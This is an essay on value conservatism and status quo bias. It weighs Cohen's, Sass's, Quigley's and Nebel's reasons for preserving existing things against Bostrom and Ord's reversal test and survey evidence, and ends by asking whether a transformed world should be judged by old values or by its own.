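A simpler explanation of why people keep old things is that the old things are more valuable. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, develops this challenge on behalf of consequentialists, who always favour the most valuable outcome. They can agree that history adds value, so that the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is worth more than another pen of the same make. The traditions of All Souls may have this kind of value and may also raise morale, so the reformed college might be worse overall. Consequentialists also have a clear test for when to stop preserving something. They would replace a historic building that has become a fire hazard when the benefits of doing so exceed the value of its beauty, its history and the pleasure it gives tourists.

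Stipulating that the replacement is better doesn't settle the matter, because people asked to imagine an old building worth slightly less than a new office block may still feel that the old building is worth more. Their judgment that we should keep it would then reflect how valuable they think it is, and would not show that we should keep less valuable things.

O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also argues that Cohen's examples don't favour his view over standard theories of value, and offers a cleaner case. Imagine two histories, each with an endless past and future and one valuable thing. In one history, the thing has always existed but stops existing on a certain day. In the other, it comes into existence on that day and lasts for ever. The thing exists for equally long in both, so a preference for the second history would suggest that destruction is bad in itself. The case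 isolates Cohen's idea but also makes it look weak. Quigley doubts that someone who saw no difference between the histories would strike us as insane, whereas someone who was always ready to trade in a spouse might.

Sass's own reply to the challenge is that a reason to preserve a thing can be stronger than a reason to create one just like it. Suppose a town can either keep its old cathedral or replace it with a theme park, which would bring jobs and give the children something to do. Many people would keep the cathedral. Now suppose there is no cathedral, and the town must choose between building the theme park and building a cathedral that would have as much historical significance as the old one by the time the park could open. Here the theme park may seem the better choice.

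Sass describes the pattern with numerical weights: 98 for the reason to preserve the old thing, 95 for the reason to create the replacement, and 90 for the reason to create the old thing if it didn't exist. If a thing's value corresponds to the reason to create it, the replacement is worth 5 more than the old thing, yet there is stronger reason to keep the old thing.

He explains the difference using what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which means giving something its due weight when deciding what to do. People who tear down a war memorial to build a theme park insult the dead, whereas those who choose a theme park over a proposed memorial have probably just set a priority, and might put up a smaller memorial somewhere else. The same idea explains why people regret some replacements and not others. We would understand an art lover who wept for a good picture that the artist had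 painted over to make a great one, but we would worry about an executive who wept for an office that the firm had replaced with a slightly larger one.

A consequentialist can reply that the disrespect is itself a bad outcome and should be counted with the others. Sass thinks this gives up much of the theory's simplicity, because a town wouldn't show more respect for its heritage by building as many future monuments as possible. Consequentialists may be willing to accept that drawback, so the examples count against their view but don't refute it.

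The idea is also hard to apply to a transformation, because respect for the past supports archives, monuments and some living traditions more clearly than it supports continuing to live as people did before. Sass wants to preserve things that put people in touch with their heritage, and a fishing boat in a museum can do that after the last crew has gone. He gives the example of Holocaust memorials, which people keep so that the Holocaust is never repeated.

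### The pain of broken attachments

Quigley observes that people become attached to the things that make up their lives. They spend time and attention on a house, a car or a team, and come to rely on its place in their routine. Losing it hurts, and they usually grieve for a time before they can welcome a replacement. So there is a reason to favour something a person is attached to over a slightly better thing that nobody is attached to. The reason applies to objects of little value, such as Cohen's eraser, and even to bad ones. In Quigley's example, people become attached to suburban life, and suburbs then turn out to be bad for distributive justice and the climate. Justice may require change, but the pain of the people who lose that way of life still counts morally against the change.

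This explains why people want to keep things, but not why they should go on wanting to. Quigley uses Cohen's idea of accepting some things as given to answer the objection that we ought to train ourselves out of our attachments so that we could accept every improvement painlessly. People who are always looking for something better tend to be miserable, even when they keep finding it, so a moderate readiness to settle for what one has is part of a good life. This readiness works best when people don't compare everything with its possible replacements. A husband who weighs the benefits of contentment each morning and concludes that his wife is still good enough is still making that comparison.

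On this account, conservatism no longer conflicts with maximising value, because the pain of loss lowers the total and the disposition to form attachments raises it. Quigley therefore leaves the argument for replacement in place and disputes only how it calculates the total. Cohen objected to treating losses only as amounts to subtract, but Quigley can accept this and say that the amounts are larger than people suppose when they look only at the objects.

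A theory based on pain also has the awkward consequence that technology could weaken the case for keeping the old world by removing the pain of losing it. Suppose a treatment made everyone stop caring about the old world the night before the new one arrived, so that nobody grieved. Quigley could object that the treatment damages a valuable disposition to accept what one has. But he justifies that disposition mainly by its contribution to happiness, and he allows that in principle people might be right to get rid of it. Someone who thinks the treatment would make things worse is probably relying on Cohen's thought that the old world deserved better, or on Nebel's that its end was bad for it.

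### From a statue to a civilisation

A way of life is less clearly a single thing to preserve than a statue is, because it consists of many people doing things in roughly the same way. But Cohen evidently thought that an institution could have particular value, and Sass extends the protection to constitutions and community traditions. If All Souls College qualifies, it would be odd to exclude the fishing village whose families took office jobs inland.

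But ways of life survive partly by changing. Suppose the village had switched from sail to diesel a century before the fish left. If that ended one way of life and began another, the diesel fishermen were living in a replacement, which then deserved preservation as much as the original had. If it didn't, the village's way of life could survive quite large changes, and perhaps some of its practices could have survived the move inland. Under existential conservatism, we should keep the existing thing, but the view doesn't specify how much of it can change before it becomes a different thing.

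The view also has a strange implication for inevitable change. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that reprints Cohen's essay, notes that Cohen's bias covers future things as well as present ones, if they will exist whatever we choose. If a replacement is certain to come, the bias applies equally to the old thing and its successor, and on this view nobody has any special reason to regret the change. That can't be a complete account of loss, because people reasonably grieve for a parent whose death was certain.

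Existing evils raise another problem. Bader asks why existing bad things shouldn't count as extra bad if existing good things deserve extra weight. Suppose an evil scores minus 10 but counts as minus 11 because it exists. Replacing it with a new evil at minus 10.5 then looks like an improvement. Once the new evil exists, it counts as about minus 11.5, so replacing it with one at minus 11 looks like another improvement. A society that kept making these replacements would become more miserable at every step while believing that it was making progress. A conservative can avoid this by restricting the bias to good things, but then has to explain why it doesn't apply to bad things too.

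On Nebel's view, a way of life needs both status-value and a good of its own. The second requirement is fairly easy to meet. Nebel is sympathetic to broad theories on which things can go well for purposeful activities, and he thinks a friendship is better off if it lasts longer. The purposes of fishing include feeding the village and training the next skipper, and things go badly for fishing when these fail. The status-value requirement excludes more. Things could go well for the Nazi Party, but nobody should want them to, so it lacks status-value. A slave society would also lack it, however old its customs were.

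It is still doubtful that the good of a way of life matters much apart from the good of the people in it. A village might keep its customs alive only because parents hide the outside world from their children, who do badly as a result. It's hard to find a reason for this arrangement that isn't about some person, such as a grandfather who would hate to see the customs end. If the customs mattered in themselves, we would expect to feel at least some reason to keep them for their own sake, and many people will feel none.

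Nebel's view supports preserving people more strongly than preserving what they do, since hardly anyone denies that people are worth caring about for their own sakes or that things can go well for them. It applies most directly to the replacement of humanity by other beings. Scheffler's work on why the living should care about humanity's survival is also relevant to that case. A transformation might instead keep people but alter them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, consider whether Cohen's conservatism raises a new challenge to technologies that would do this.

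Attachment avoids these puzzles, because people clearly are attached to their ways of life and are hurt by losing them. But those people eventually die. Suppose the last person who remembers the fishing village dies sixty years after the move. On Quigley's account, nobody remains for the loss to hurt. On Scheffler's, nobody values the old life any more, unless people have come to know it from books and stories, and the grandchildren now have reason to preserve the inland town. Nebel thinks we should expect something like this, since it would be implausible to stay loyal for ever to whatever came first. So attachment gives people reason to resist a transformation for a generation or two, then that reason disappears and attachment starts to give people reason to preserve the new world. If the gains last for many centuries, these reasons will usually bear more on how quickly the change should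 happen than on whether it should.

This makes the reason to preserve something too easy to remove. A government that wanted the harbour for a container port could stop teaching children to fish and wait sixty years. By then nobody would object, but something would still seem to have gone wrong. One explanation is that the old skippers wanted to hand their life on, and the government wronged them by preventing it. Another is that respect can outlast the people who made a thing. The builders of the Pyramids are long dead, yet destroying the Pyramids would still be a tragedy. But millions of living people care about the Pyramids, so the example doesn't show which explanation is right. Sass himself suggests that respect for a living indigenous culture may give a stronger reason to protect its burial sites than respect for a vanished culture would.

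Attachment can also be a reason to create a new world, since people can be attached to things that don't exist yet. In one of Quigley's examples, a person has spent years designing a dream home, and a friend who wanted to give them a house should build that one rather than a quite different house that is slightly better. Somebody who has spent thirty years planning a utopia presumably has the same kind of attachment to it. Such people are probably rarer than those attached to the present world, because it is much easier to become familiar with a real place than with an imagined one.

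### How much better the replacement must be

Cohen wouldn't say how strong the bias should be. He wrote that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about their proportions. Harry Brighouse (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, objected that the relative weight of two values is itself a philosophical question, and that people need an answer to it when they decide what to do. In the comments on his post, the philosopher Tom Hurka suggested that philosophers can make rough comparisons but may be no better than anyone else at exact ones.

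Sass doesn't give a figure either. He thinks decisions to replace valuable things perhaps ought to be hard, and that local communities and institutions are often best placed to make them. Local decision-making works for a cathedral, but a town can't decide whether the world will go through an industrial revolution.

All of these writers agree that the bias has limits. A badly needed hospital, for example, should usually take precedence over a historic building. Bader argues that people should replace an existing thing only if the gain exceeds the extra value the thing has because it exists. Quigley suggests that the bias could work as a multiplier. A moderate conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it really is, and an indefensibly extreme one as three times as valuable.

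Whatever the multiplier, the verdict depends heavily on what counts as familiar. In the earlier example, the unchanged world had 12,000 points and the changed world had 14,000. If the multiplier of 1.2 applies to everything in the unchanged world, that world counts as 14,400, and people should keep it. But nobody is familiar yet with the lives of people born later. If the multiplier applies only to the 6,000 points in the lives of people alive now, the unchanged world counts as 13,200, and people should give it up.

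A fixed threshold also has the odd effect that people can refuse every small improvement in a series but accept the same improvements all at once. Suppose a society accepts a new world only if it is at least 5 percent better than the present one, and imagine 100 further worlds, each 1 percent better than the one before. People in each world would refuse the next one. But the last world is about 2.7 times as good as the starting world, so people in the starting world would accept it if it were offered to them directly. They would accept any world from the fifth onwards, since the fifth is about 5.1 percent better than their own.

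The rule blocks gradual improvement but allows a sudden leap, even though the leap may destroy far more of what people know and give them no time to form new attachments. A more extreme conservative, who required a new world to be three times as good as ours, would refuse even the last world in the series. Quigley is surely right that this requirement is too strong, since it would mean rejecting a world 2.7 times as good as ours just to keep what we have.

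The rule goes wrong because it depends only on the size of the gain, not the size of the loss. One repair is to apply the threshold to each practice that people would lose, instead of to the world as a whole, but this could still let people replace a whole civilisation one practice at a time. Suppose a world consists of 100 practices worth 1 point each, and people can swap them one at a time for practices worth 2. The first swap makes the world only 1 percent better, but the new practice is twice as good as the old one, so the repaired rule allows the swap. It allows the other 99 for the same reason, and the result is a world worth 200 points with none of its original practices. A conservative who wants to protect a civilisation, and not just its parts, needs a further reason that applies to the whole.

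Quigley also suggests that the bias determines how much harm people put up with before they consider replacing something. This fits how people treat their marriages and their towns, and it avoids the puzzle about steps, because people never consider most small improvements. But it gives much less protection to the present world as a whole, since the daily toll of disease and ageing seems serious enough for people to consider a replacement.

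A bias towards what exists can also protect a mistake. Suppose the present world is worth 100 points, and people can replace it with a world worth 103 or one worth 106. Under the 5 percent rule, they should refuse the first and accept the second. But suppose they choose the world worth 103 anyway. To replace it, they would now need one worth at least 108.15, so under the rule they should turn down the world worth 106, which they should have chosen to begin with. Bader finds it strange that a choice that was wrong when people made it leaves them with nothing to correct. After a transformation, the people who turned down the better world might have lived several generations before the people who, under the rule, should stay in the worse one.

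## Whether reluctance to accept change is a bias

Cohen's case for keeping existing things rests largely on how people react to examples like the statue and the college, but a critic can reply that these reactions are mistaken. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, calls status quo bias irrational and treats value conservatism as the same bias turned into a theory. If that's right, the feeling that a town should keep its old cathedral is evidence about human psychology rather than about the cathedral's value. To assess this objection, we need to know how strong the bias is and whether anyone can tell a biased preference for keeping things as they are from a well-founded one.

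### How strongly people favour what is already in place

In the classic experiment, the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988, *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*) gave 486 students, mostly first-year business students, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one version of a question, the student inherits a large sum of money from a great-uncle and chooses among four ways to invest it. In other versions, the student inherits a portfolio with a significant part already invested in one of the four, and is told that the costs of switching are insignificant. Each student saw only one version.

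| Investment | Share choosing it when the uncle already held it | Share choosing it when he left only money | Share choosing it when he held one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

People chose each investment most often when the uncle already held it. The groups were small (only 28 students saw the version with money alone), and only the result for municipal bonds is convincing by itself, but most of the other questions showed the same pattern. Pooling the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if a share *n* of people choose an option when there is no existing option, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the existing one. By this formula, if two election candidates would otherwise split the vote evenly, the incumbent wins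 by about 59 to 41. The bias adds most to options that few people would otherwise choose. An option that 10 percent of people would choose without it rises to about 25 percent, while one that 90 percent would choose rises only to about 92.

The students were unpaid and chose with imaginary money, so a replication matters. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, registered their plans in advance and put the questions to two groups of American online workers, of 311 and 316 people. They found the bias in three of the four questions they tried. They measured its size with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions and counts 0.5 as a medium difference. The difference between each option's popularity as the existing one and as an alternative ranged from 0.16 to 0.47 for the investments and from 0.27 to 0.75 for a choice between jobs.

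In the fourth question, people chose the colour of a car they had ordered, and the bias was weak or absent. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour only requires telling the dealer, whereas changing jobs may mean moving house and making new friends. Some people who kept the existing job may have sensibly allowed for difficulties that weren't mentioned in the question. This explanation works less well for the investment question, where people were told to ignore the costs of switching.

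Attachment can produce the same pattern. In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then let them swap. About half should have received the gift they liked less, but 90 percent kept what they had. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) accept that these students may have grown fond of their gifts, which needn't be irrational. Bostrom and Ord are concerned instead with the mistake of judging one outcome better than another because it is the present one.

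It can be hard to tell whether people who resist change are biased or value what they would lose. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that the government had to relocate to mine the lignite beneath it. Planners suggested scores of layouts for the new site, and the townspeople chose one extraordinarily similar to the winding plan of the old town, which had grown up over centuries without much design. The two economists present this as status quo bias, since a modern layout would presumably have been more efficient. But the townspeople were about to lose everything else about the place, and they may have wanted to keep the one part they could take with them.

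### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for cases like this, where both sides appeal to intuition and each can accuse the other of bias. Their main example is a safe, affordable way to raise human intelligence, which many people think would make the world worse.

1. Someone thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. We ask whether lowering it would have good consequences.
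3. If they say no, they are committed to thinking that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move either way would make things worse.
4. Intelligence could have many possible levels, and few of them can be local optima, so it would be surprising if ours happened to be one.
5. They therefore owe us an explanation, and if they can't give one, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

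People can pass the test in two ways. One is to want the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, objects to parents choosing their children's genes, but he also seems to think that parents already control their children too much, so he isn't defending the present level of control. The other is to explain why the present level is a good one. If everyone became four inches taller, for example, we would have to rebuild doorways and cars for no obvious benefit.

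The test works well on some of the things a transformation would change, most clearly lifespan. In a report on biotechnology, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, but it said it wouldn't favour shortening lives either, and it denied that the present average was ideal. As Bostrom and Ord complain, it never explained how these views fit together. Wealth is similar. Someone who thinks having ten times as much money would spoil people should say whether having a tenth as much would improve them. If not, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the right amount is what people in rich countries have now, particularly as their grandparents had less and many of them thought that was the right amount.

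But the test is much less informative about large changes than about small ones, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote. Suppose the best lifespan were 200 years, and a life got steadily worse the further its length was from 200. Then 80 years would be 120 too short, and the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model of superintelligence would be 1,200 too long. Someone could prefer 80 years to both 60 and 1,400 without thinking 80 was ideal, but they would still have to welcome 100. So, unlike the 5 percent rule for keeping familiar things, the test supports gradual improvement better than a leap.

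The test fails altogether when a change has no opposite. Living longer has a clear opposite, but there is none for a fishing village's families taking office jobs inland. Office workers taking up fishing wouldn't count, since they would be giving up their own way of life too. A person could regret both changes without claiming that any quantity was at its best level. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

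We could break the transformation into parts and test each one separately. Take Katja Grace's wish that friends should be able to be of use to each other. She passes the test if she would like people to need each other more than they do now, as they did before washing machines and pensions. Otherwise, she has to explain why we now need each other by just the right amount, which seems difficult. But testing each part doesn't settle whether the whole change is good, because the parts may be good or bad only in combination. Longer lives, for example, might be wonderful if people still had something to do, but dreary if they didn't.

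### Poison in the water supply

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, is meant for people who accept that the present isn't ideal but think changing it would be too burdensome or risky. In their example, a chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply and can't be removed. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and surely people should take it.

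Years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they have ever been, because the therapy will still be working. It would be absurd for them to poison the water to stay as they are. But leaving the water alone has much the same consequences as using the therapy would have had if there had never been any poison. So if leaving the water alone is good, using the therapy in that case would be good too. And in judging that it is good to leave the water alone, we have already taken account of the risks and the difficulty of adjusting.

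This clever argument creates a problem for value conservatives. The people drinking the clean water will presumably lose some of their existing way of life as they become more intelligent. If that loss gave them a strong reason to resist the change, they would have some reason to favor the poison, but hardly anyone feels that they do. A conservative can answer that poisoning people is wrong for other reasons, and Bostrom and Ord allow that there may be a moral difference between acting and letting something happen. But it's hard to believe that these points fully explain why people reject the poison.

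The argument is less convincing when applied to a civilisation. Suppose a crop disease threatens to make everyone poor, and a society builds farming machines that keep its income exactly where it was. When the disease dies out, nobody wants to smash the machines, and the society gets rich. But by then the farmhands have left for the towns and their villages are empty. Refusing to smash the machines shows only that people don't want to go back, perhaps because there isn't much left to go back to, and not that getting rich this way would have been good without the disease. In the water example, the therapy and the poison cancel out and nothing else changes in the meantime. It's hard to think of a social transformation that would leave everything else unchanged.

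### When the present may be the best available point

Bostrom and Ord discuss several explanations that could satisfy the reversal test, but they don't think any of them justifies opposing raising intelligence. Some look stronger as objections to transforming a society.

Adaptation is a good reason to leave the size of the human heart alone, because natural selection would have removed hearts that were much too large or small for the body. It is a weaker reason to leave other traits alone. A sweet tooth was useful when food was scarce but is harmful now, and evolution favors traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not they make people happy. A conservative might say that customs and institutions have also adapted to one another, so changing any of them is likely to do harm. This is probably partly true, and Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that status quo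 bias itself has some lasting adaptive value. But customs may survive because they benefit the powerful, and customs that suit present conditions may stop working when a transformation changes those conditions.

The second explanation is the difficulty of the transition. The metric system may be better than American units, but perhaps not by enough to justify replacing every road sign. Bostrom and Ord reply that people go through a transition only once, while the benefits are permanent. This reply is stronger for road signs than for a transformation, because the disruption from a transformation may last for most of somebody's life. For example, a skipper who is 50 when the fish leave won't have another career at sea when the economy recovers.

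We can test how much of our reluctance comes from the trouble of changing by imagining that trouble removed. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, supposes that a genie offers to move British traffic to the right. The signs would change by magic, drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right, and there would be no extra accidents. Many people would then see no reason to keep driving on the left. If the genie offered the fishing families vivid memories of growing up in an office town, I think most of us would still have doubts. So our reluctance about the village doesn't come only from the trouble of changing.

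Risk is the third explanation. Bostrom and Ord point out that an unpredictable change may also turn out much better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe couldn't have foreseen music, literature or jokes. This is a fair point, but the creatures who gained from the change were very unlike the tribe, and *Australopithecus* is extinct. The example better illustrates the impersonal gain that total utilitarians care about than a risk that benefited those who took it. Bostrom and Ord also note that greater intelligence would help people guard against other dangers, such as pandemics. Whether a transformation would reduce risk overall depends on what kind it is, and their test can't determine that.

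### Nebel's defence of the bias

Nebel accepts that people favour the status quo but denies that this is always irrational. He thinks one sign of the bias is that a person would stop preferring something if they learned it wasn't the present state.

Many economists think preferences are irrational only if they depend on ignorance or confusion, or fail to serve the person's other preferences. Nebel argues that people who think this have no good grounds for objecting to status quo bias. People show this bias even when they know as much about the alternatives as about the existing option. Favouring whatever happens to exist now is also no more arbitrary than caring what happens to oneself, which is not irrational.

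Nebel thinks there can be a positive reason for the bias if some things are worth preferring whatever people want. He takes this reason from Cohen's value conservatism. A person could oppose both raising and lowering intelligence, without claiming that the present level is best, because either change might destroy something valuable in our existing ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the reasons for raising intelligence may still be stronger.

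This answers the accusation that such people must be confused, but it doesn't show that they are right. The critic attributes belief in value conservatism to bias, and Nebel says that the bias can be rational if value conservatism is true. The experiments provide a little evidence that doesn't depend on who is right about that. Nobody thinks that a great-uncle's municipal bonds are valuable for their own sake, but people still favoured them when he already held them. Nebel's principle can't justify that, and it would be odd if the tendency disappeared when people considered things they do value for their own sake, such as cathedrals. So some of our reluctance to lose valuable things is probably bias, even if some of it is reasonable.

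Another worry is that defending the bias also means defending people who have learned to like bad situations. A wife whose husband dominates her may come to prefer being dominated. Nebel replies that domination gives her reasons to want something else, whatever she now prefers. In another of his examples, Erin fails as a dancer, becomes a painter, and trains herself to prefer painting. The new preference may be good for her to have, but it doesn't make a painter's life better for her than a dancer's would have been. The same caution applies to people who learn to love a new world because they can't have the old one back. Nebel warns that people may use his principle to rationalise keeping things as they are, and says that injustice and harm usually matter more than preserving what is valuable.

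### How well people judge change

Even a sound reason to avoid losses is no use if people are bad at noticing what they have lost. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 survey questions asked of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming less moral. On 84 percent of the questions, most people said yes, and they were as likely to say so at the start of the period as at the end. Surveys of 354,120 people in 59 other countries gave a similar result.

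They also asked 347 Americans to rate how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times. Participants rated people in 2020 lower than people in the year they were born, by 1.08 standard deviations, which is a large difference. In a further study of 319 people, participants thought that individuals had got worse as they aged, and that the young adults who replaced older people were worse than those they replaced. The second result gives anyone with a low opinion of humanity's successors some reason to doubt that opinion.

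But when pollsters asked people about the present instead, for example whether others had treated them with respect the day before, the answers didn't get worse over the years. These surveys put 107 questions to about 4.5 million people between 1965 and 2020. Mastroianni and Gilbert conclude that the decline is an illusion, and suggest that it comes from biases in the information people come across and in what they remember. One objection is that standards may have slipped along with behaviour, so that people now call something respectful that their grandparents would have called rude. That is less plausible for questions about particular acts, such as whether someone had carried a stranger's shopping.

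This is the best evidence here against trusting a general sense that things are getting worse, but it doesn't show that people imagine every loss. The same Americans recognised progress where it had clearly happened, with 59 percent saying that the treatment of African Americans had improved. A transformation might also affect things other than ordinary kindness, and some of the losses people report are real, as when a skipper says that the fishing has gone.

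People are also less gloomy when the question is about life in general. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked about 43,000 people in 38 countries whether life was better or worse for people like them than it had been fifty years before. In the median country, 43 percent said better and 38 percent said worse. The share saying better ranged from 88 percent in Vietnam, which had been at war fifty years earlier, to 10 percent in Venezuela, where the economy was collapsing. Answers to such surveys seem to reflect a country's recent history more than whether people dislike change as such.

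People may underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. Critics have objected that this compares memories with predictions, so the gap could arise because people exaggerate how much they used to differ. If the illusion is real, it weakens some fears of radical change, because people who can't imagine enjoying a new world may be underestimating how much their tastes will change. But it's a bigger problem for anyone who expects to steer a transformation by their present values, since they may not keep those values for as long as they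 expect.

Research on adaptation also supports both sides. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last, so we may expect to grieve for the old world longer than we would. But people don't adapt to everything. Lucas (2007) used two large national panel surveys to follow people who became disabled, 679 in one and 272 in the other, for several years before and after. Their happiness fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations and recovered little. In German data, Clark and colleagues (2008) found that people adapted fully to divorce and the death of a spouse, but men adapted very little to unemployment.

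The last result is probably the most relevant to a transformation that leaves people with nothing useful to do. It may still be a poor guide, because an unemployed man today has less money than his neighbours and may feel ashamed of being out of work. If nobody had a job and everybody was rich, both problems might go away. But he would still have nobody who needed him, and the German data can't show how much of his unhappiness comes from not being needed.

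## Judging a new world by old values or by its own

Even people with no bias about change would need a standard to judge it by, and a radical change may also alter people's standards. Suppose the people of the old world and the people of the new one each score both worlds out of ten.

| | Old world | New world |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by people of the old world | 8 | 4 |
| Scored by people of the new world | 3 | 9 |

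Each group prefers its own world. The descendants give the new world 9 and the fishing families give the old one 8, but this doesn't show that the new world is better, because the two groups may be measuring different things. The fishing families might score a world by whether people have skills that others depend on, and their descendants by how free people are to live as they like. In that case, a 9 for freedom isn't more than an 8 for being needed, just as nine litres isn't more than eight metres. The two groups could agree on every fact about both worlds and still give these scores.

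### Four ways to choose a standard

The people of the old world could keep their own standard. In *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1979) defends something close to this. He would strongly prefer the preservation of the human race to its eventual replacement by a more excellent species, and he doesn't think worse of himself for it. He takes the same view of someone who wants Welsh culture to continue, even if they know that something more excellent could grow in its place. This is a good defence of acting from love, but it doesn't help us rank the worlds, because Adams grants that the replacement might be better.

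If the old standard settled which world is better, every earlier generation's standard would have had the same authority, and slaveholders would have been entitled to judge abolition by the values of a slave society. People also don't always treat their present values as final. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, and is thinking of spending more time with a friend who gets the balance right. A society could want to change its standards for the same reason.

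Judging a new world by its own values has the opposite fault, because a change can meet that standard by making people approve of it. Pettigrew discusses a version of this problem that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are small interventions meant to steer people's choices. If a nudge leads someone to a choice that changes their values, they may later approve of the nudge only because their values changed. The new standard also can't settle which of several possible new worlds is better when the people of each would prefer their own.

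Both groups presumably want health, food and freedom from severe pain, so they could agree to judge by these alone. These shared values help rule out terrible worlds, and they explain why comparisons with the Middle Ages seem so easy. But a well-run prison could provide all three. In the example, the old world's people may already have given the new world full credit for its better medicine when they scored it 4. Judging only by the shared values would then ignore everything that lowered their score, although they never agreed that health was all that mattered.

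The most promising standard is ideal reflection, or what people would value if they knew all the relevant facts, could vividly imagine each life and made no mistakes in reasoning. Under this standard, neither group's present opinions are final, and preferences that rest on false beliefs would drop out. But people who start from different values might reflect perfectly and still disagree. Their scores might only move closer, for example from 8 and 4 to 7 and 5.

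An ideal judge may also be unable to compare the two worlds. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also changes their core preferences. Tasting durian can do the first. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, hearing that the fruit smells like dead rats doesn't tell people what it tastes like or how much they will value it. Paul's main example of an experience that does both is becoming a parent. If a transformation is like this, an ideal judge would have to live in both worlds, but living in the second might change the values they were using to compare them.

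The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several replies. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Nomy Arpaly blames poor imagination. Most people have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but they could have worked it out. These replies seem right about much of any transformation, since the skipper can, for example, ask a cousin about office work. They are least convincing for extreme changes such as gaining a new sense, which people might need to enjoy the unknown goods Bostrom hopes for. So ideal reflection can correct many mistakes about a new world, but we can't count on it to show which world is better.

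### Whether later gladness justifies a change

People who defend a transformation often predict that later generations will be glad of it. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) examines the same kind of reasoning in personal decisions. It sometimes works well. For example, Harman will be glad tomorrow if she stays in to write a paper instead of going to a film, and this helps her see that she should stay in.

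She then considers the parents of Stevie, a deaf baby who could have a cochlear implant. If they refuse it, Stevie will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult, with friends, interests and strengths that his deafness has shaped. His parents will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone utterly different. They can therefore predict that they will be glad they refused, but Harman denies that this shows they should refuse.

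Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. The parents will later prefer to have refused the implant, and this preference will be reasonable.
2. If someone can foresee having a reasonable preference, and won't be in a worse position to judge by then, they should have that preference now.
3. So the parents should prefer now to refuse.
4. So they should refuse.

Harman rejects the second premise. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, so it makes sense to defer to a later self who is at least as well placed to find it. But what we can reasonably prefer also depends on whom we love. The parents of a deaf man of twenty love the person he has become, whereas the parents of a baby don't yet love that person, because he doesn't exist in that form. The baby's parents could later be reasonably glad that they refused the implant, but that doesn't give them a reason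 to refuse it today.

The example relies on her view that the parents should prefer to cure the baby, which she admits is controversial. Her less controversial case is a fourteen-year-old girl deciding whether to have a child. If the girl has a child now, she will love it and be glad she had it, but if she waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. Since she would approve of either choice afterward, she can't use that approval to decide between them, yet she should plainly wait.

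Asking which choice would make someone gladder doesn't help, because people's approval can be strongest when love causes it. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would make Mary and the other four considerably worse off. But if she had the child, she would find the thought of the child not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only mildly glad about having been prudent.

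People born after a transformation owe it their existence, their friends, their work and their children. They would probably be glad of any transformation that left them with lives worth living, just as people in an unchanged world would probably be glad that it never happened.

Harman still counts later gladness as evidence that a choice was right, but lists things that can undermine that evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love and attachment, or arise because people cannot identify with who they would otherwise have been. The last two will be very common after a transformation.

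People's later approval of a change may be only weak evidence that it was good. Suppose a change is equally likely to have been good or bad, and that later people would approve of 95 percent of good changes and, because they grow attached to whatever they have, 85 percent of bad ones. Learning that they approve raises the probability that the change was good only from 50 percent to about 53 percent, whereas learning that they regret it lowers the probability to 25 percent. These figures are invented, but whenever people would approve of almost anything, their regret is much stronger evidence than their approval.

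Regret can mislead too. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present standards, but writing it would raise her standards so much that she would regret it. People in a new world might similarly learn to mind things that nobody used to notice, and their complaints would then be partly a sign of what they had learned.

### Lives that rest on past wrongs

Adams notes that his parents would probably never have met without the First World War. We almost certainly owe our lives to many of the evils in history, so it is hard to wholly regret them without regretting that we exist.

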